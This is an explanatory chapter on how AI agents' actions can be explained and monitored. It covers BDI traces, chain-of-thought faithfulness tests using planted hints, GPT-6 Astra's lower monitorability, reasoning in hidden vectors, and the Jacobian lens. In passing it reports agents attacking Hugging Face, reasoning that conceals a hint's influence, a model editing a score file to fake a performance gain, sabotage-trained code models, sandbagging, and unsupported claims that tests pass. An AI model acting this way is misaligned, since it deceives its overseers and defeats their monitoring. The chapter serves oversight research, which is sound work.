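In July 2026, some of the agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that reading the agents' reasoning text was one of the few ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*). But an agent's written reasoning may not describe what caused its actions, and how far people can rely on it depends partly on the agent's architecture.

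### Logs, causes and explanations

Suppose the delivery robot is on its way to an office when it turns round and drives to its charger. Its log of inputs and actions contains three lines:

```
14:02:05  battery: 9 per cent
14:02:05  message: office closed
14:02:06  command: drive to charger
```

A delivery robot has one plan for recharging when its battery is below 10 per cent and another for waiting at the charger when an office is closed. Either plan would produce a log showing that the robot went to the charger. To find out which plan it followed, an engineer needs to see the stored beliefs and selected plan that caused the robot to go there. A customer who wants to know why her parcel is late needs a readable explanation, such as "I went to recharge because my battery was low". That explanation is correct only if it agrees with those beliefs and that plan.

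In a BDI agent, the interpreter that selects the plan can also record it:

```
belief added:   battery_low
plan selected:  recharge (guard: B battery_low)
action:         drive to charger
```

This trace records the belief and the rule that selected the action. The engineer can also restore the state from just before the choice, delete battery_low and run the program again. The robot would still drive to the charger, because the plan for closed offices would apply instead. The trace correctly records the plan that ran, but the low battery made no difference to where the robot went.

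If a language model controls the robot, the scaffold gives the model the same battery reading and message. The model might write "The battery is low, so I should recharge" and then request the same command. The log shows that the sentence came before the request, but not that it caused it. The same network produced both, and no rule in the software connects them. The engineer can test the explanation by repeating the run many times with the battery at 80 per cent. If the model still nearly always sends the robot to the charger, the original explanation was at best incomplete.

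*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats a language model agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls, as the counterpart of a program's execution trace. The comparison is useful for storing and searching records. But a program's trace can include the variables that determined its next step, while the reasoning steps in a trajectory are text the model produced and may not show what determined the agent's next action.

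### Selecting reasons from a BDI trace

A complete trace is usually too long to serve as an explanation. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the typical solution, in which a log records all of a BDI agent's beliefs, goals and actions, and an algorithm selects the relevant ones when somebody asks for an explanation.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives exact rules for this selection. In his example, an agent can get free coffee from a kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. It could also have borrowed a card, and it had money, but Ann was out. Asked why it fetched its own card, the algorithm returns six reasons:

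| Reason | Why the algorithm includes it |
|---|---|
| Goal: get kitchen coffee | Fetching the card is a step towards this goal |
| Belief: it has its own card | The action requires this |
| Belief: a staff card is available | The kitchen option requires this |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | This ruled out office coffee |
| Preference: its own card over a colleague's | Both cards were available |
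| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | It had the money for shop coffee |

When people ask why an agent acted as it did, they often have a particular alternative in mind. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the algorithm drops the reasons that apply equally to both. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use that one.

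The preferences are weaker evidence than the beliefs because the algorithm infers them from the agent's choice. If two options were available and the agent took one, the algorithm reports that the agent preferred it. Winikoff provides a separate label for options that an agent tries in a fixed order, and the algorithm reports no preference among them. If an engineer mislabels these options, the explanation will include a preference even though the agent merely took the first option on its list.

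Even a correct explanation may not help its reader. Winikoff tested the explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter, contrastive kind and trusted the system more after reading it, though more trust is desirable only if the agent deserves it. He found no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

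### Sending every reason to one component

People can use a trace to explain only what was recorded in it. Luckcuck and colleagues' design for a nuclear waste rover therefore sends all information to a Central Executive, which consists of the BDI agent and an Explainer. Other components can exchange data directly only if the Central Executive receives the same data at the same time.

The sensor software interprets raw readings before passing them to the agent. The Explainer stores the raw readings, the beliefs derived from them, the plan the agent selected, and what triggered that plan.

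For example, the rover might set off from waypoint A towards B, detect an obstacle and go to C instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can trace the change of plan to the belief in an obstacle, and that belief to a sensor reading. It can also show her the camera image so she can judge whether the obstacle was real. The image is important because the design allows trained networks for tasks such as classifying images, and a BDI trace cannot show why a network reported an obstacle.

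The Explainer can also answer questions about actions the rover has not taken. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste. The Explainer gives the agent the instruction as a dry run, identifies the condition that blocks the plan, and reports that the map places X within the forbidden distance. Dry runs require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and an engineer would have to make sure that they never move the real rover. Each dry run tests only one instruction under one set of beliefs, so it cannot replace model checking.

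The paper works through these two examples but reports no test with users. The studies it cites on which explanations people prefer had only 30 and 38 participants. In one, people often preferred explanations that mention a goal, but the researchers suggested the reason may be that these explanations were longer. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend giving less detail in an emergency, so that reading the explanation does not delay the operator.

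### When a model needs its written reasoning

Many language models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. How informative this text is depends on whether the model needs it to reach its answer.

A standard language model passes each token, a word or part of a word, through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation takes more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back in later passes. Suppose a model cannot multiply 47 by 86 in one pass. It writes that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds the two to get 4,042. An engineer can change 3,760 to 3,670 before the addition and let the model continue. If it answers 3,952, the written line affected the answer. If it still answers 4,042, it either corrected the error or did not use the line.

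A model that can do the multiplication in one pass can give the right answer whether it writes the same two lines, a different derivation or nothing. As models become able to do more without writing out the steps, their text can become a poorer record of how they do the same task.

### Testing whether the text mentions a cause

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by adding a cause they control. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a design in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it after a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They choose the hinted option at random from those the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers examine whether its written reasoning reflects that influence.

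*Lie to Me* (2026) used hints to compare models' reasoning text with their final answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the reasoning text mentioned the hint and the percentage in which the final answer did, for the three models with the largest gaps between the two.

| Model | Reasoning text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
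| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An inspector who could read these models' reasoning text would usually learn about the hint, but a user who saw only their answers almost never would. Across all the models, the reasoning text acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

The overall rate of faithful reasoning depended on the method used to judge it. A language model judge gave a rate of 69.7 per cent, while a combination of text patterns and another language model gave 82.6 per cent. For hints that tested whether a model would defer to someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Such disagreement can't easily explain the difference between reasoning text and answers, which is too large, but it makes the overall rate much less certain.

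*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look at option C again and find a good reason for it. If that reason determines the answer, the text describes a real cause but leaves out the opinion that led to it. This may be enough to check the argument, but not to find out whether outsiders can influence the agent.

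### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can work out what a model did, or why, from the available records.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performs a task, and a second model answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. The researchers compare this verdict with what they know to be true. The score takes account of both correct alarms and correct all-clears, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything. The monitor sees the inputs and one of three further records:

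| Record | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | Lower at most lengths of text |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row occurred because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The difference shrank when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. But in one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did, the opposite of the pattern in *Lie to Me*. An inspector who reads only the reasoning or only the final answer can therefore miss a cause that appears in the other.

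OpenAI also found that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models when it is not allowed to reason in writing, which fits the explanation that the model relies less on written reasoning. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the written record still seems more useful for tasks that need long reasoning.

The scores also depend on the monitor, which was GPT-5.6 Sol itself. When OpenAI's researchers read some of the runs, they traced several differences between the models to mistakes by the monitor or the grader. Lower monitorability does not mean worse behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But if a model's record becomes less informative, outsiders have less evidence to check such a claim. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing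 methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

Some newer architectures let a model reason for longer without writing anything. Kahn describes looped Transformers, which feed the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before producing a token. This output is a vector, a long list of numbers that people cannot read.

For example, a model with 60 layers normally performs 60 layer operations per token. If it runs a block of 20 of those layers ten times, it performs 240. The model may then do a calculation between two tokens that used to need several written steps. If a model did all its reasoning this way, its final answer would be the only readable text. Looped models are attractive because they can need less computing power. Kahn reports studies in which they matched standard models while using 50 to 90 per cent less.

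The news site The Information reported that Astra uses this method. Kahn writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. No published comparison isolates the effect of the loops, so the decline in Astra's monitorability cannot be confidently attributed to looping. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried that other companies would copy the method and take it further.

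A log of tool calls and a checker between the model and its tools would both still work after such a change, because neither depends on the reasoning text. But the agent's intentions would be harder to determine. OpenAI gives the example of a model that performs badly on a test. An inspector who sees only its actions may be unable to tell whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose.

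### Reading internal representations

Inspectors can also examine the model's internal vectors directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

Let h be the vector at one layer and one position in the text. The researchers calculate how small changes to h would change the last layer at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and 1,000 sample texts, which gives one matrix J per layer. The lens then skips the remaining layers and calculates

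scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's own matrix for converting its last layer into scores for tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores form a short list that a person can read.

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of work by its own researchers, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern for "spider" appears partway through the model's layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether this pattern affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with the one for "ant", and the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is stronger evidence about a cause than a sentence in a chain of thought, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and observed the effect.

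The lens can also provide evidence that a log lacks. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The log would show the edit, but the lens also listed "manipulation" while the model was writing the false values, which suggests that the edit was not an accident. The word is open to interpretation, however, because it can also refer to ordinary work with data. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens listed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even when the output looked unremarkable. Such words can be a reason to investigate a model, but they don't establish that a particular output is harmful.

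The lens misses much of the model's processing. The patterns it identifies account for less than a tenth of internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. An inspector therefore cannot conclude that a concept played no part just because its word is missing from the list.

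The method requires access to the model's internal values, which companies usually lack if they can use the model only through its developer's interface. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The lens might also work on looped models because it reads vectors instead of text, but Gurnee and colleagues developed it for standard Transformers, in which each layer runs once per token.

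### Whether records help people find faults

A record has to be usable as well as accurate. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) notes that a coding agent's trace often runs to hundreds of lines, which even experienced developers find hard to follow. A general-purpose language model's explanations of such traces varied in quality and focus.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) tested whether presenting an agent's logs better helps people find faults. Its debugger separates the agent's exchanges with the model from its exchanges with tools, summarises each event in a sentence and shows every change to the code. Half of the twelve participants, all computer science students or doctoral candidates, used the debugger, and the other half used raw logs. They had 12 minutes to find each of two faults in the scaffolds of coding agents.

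| Task | Raw logs | Debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | 2 of 12 attempts (17%) | 6 of 10 attempts (60%) |
| Answer questions about a run | 64% | 67% |

The researchers excluded one member of the debugger group from the search for faults because that person had earlier experience with the agents. They report that the debugger group did significantly better at finding both faults. However, each fault was found by only three of the five remaining people in that group, compared with one of six in the other group. If the debugger made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise about one time in five. The study is encouraging but too small to establish how much the debugger helps, and the groups differed little in how well they understood a run. The faults were in ordinary software, so the study does not show whether people can use a trace to find out why a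 model made a bad choice.

In one of the faults, a tool in the agent RepairAgent reported that it had changed the code when it had not. People with the debugger could see that the files were unchanged, but those with the raw logs had a message reporting success.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes another way to avoid relying on the agent's account. For each requirement of a task, the method infers from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating the requirement as met. It then looks for evidence, keeping the agent's statements separate from the results that tools return. If an agent submits its code after writing that the tests pass, but no tool result shows that they do, the method flags the discrepancy in its report. The method would probably not have caught RepairAgent's fault, because the false statement in that case came from the tool. Detecting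 that fault requires a record of the files themselves.
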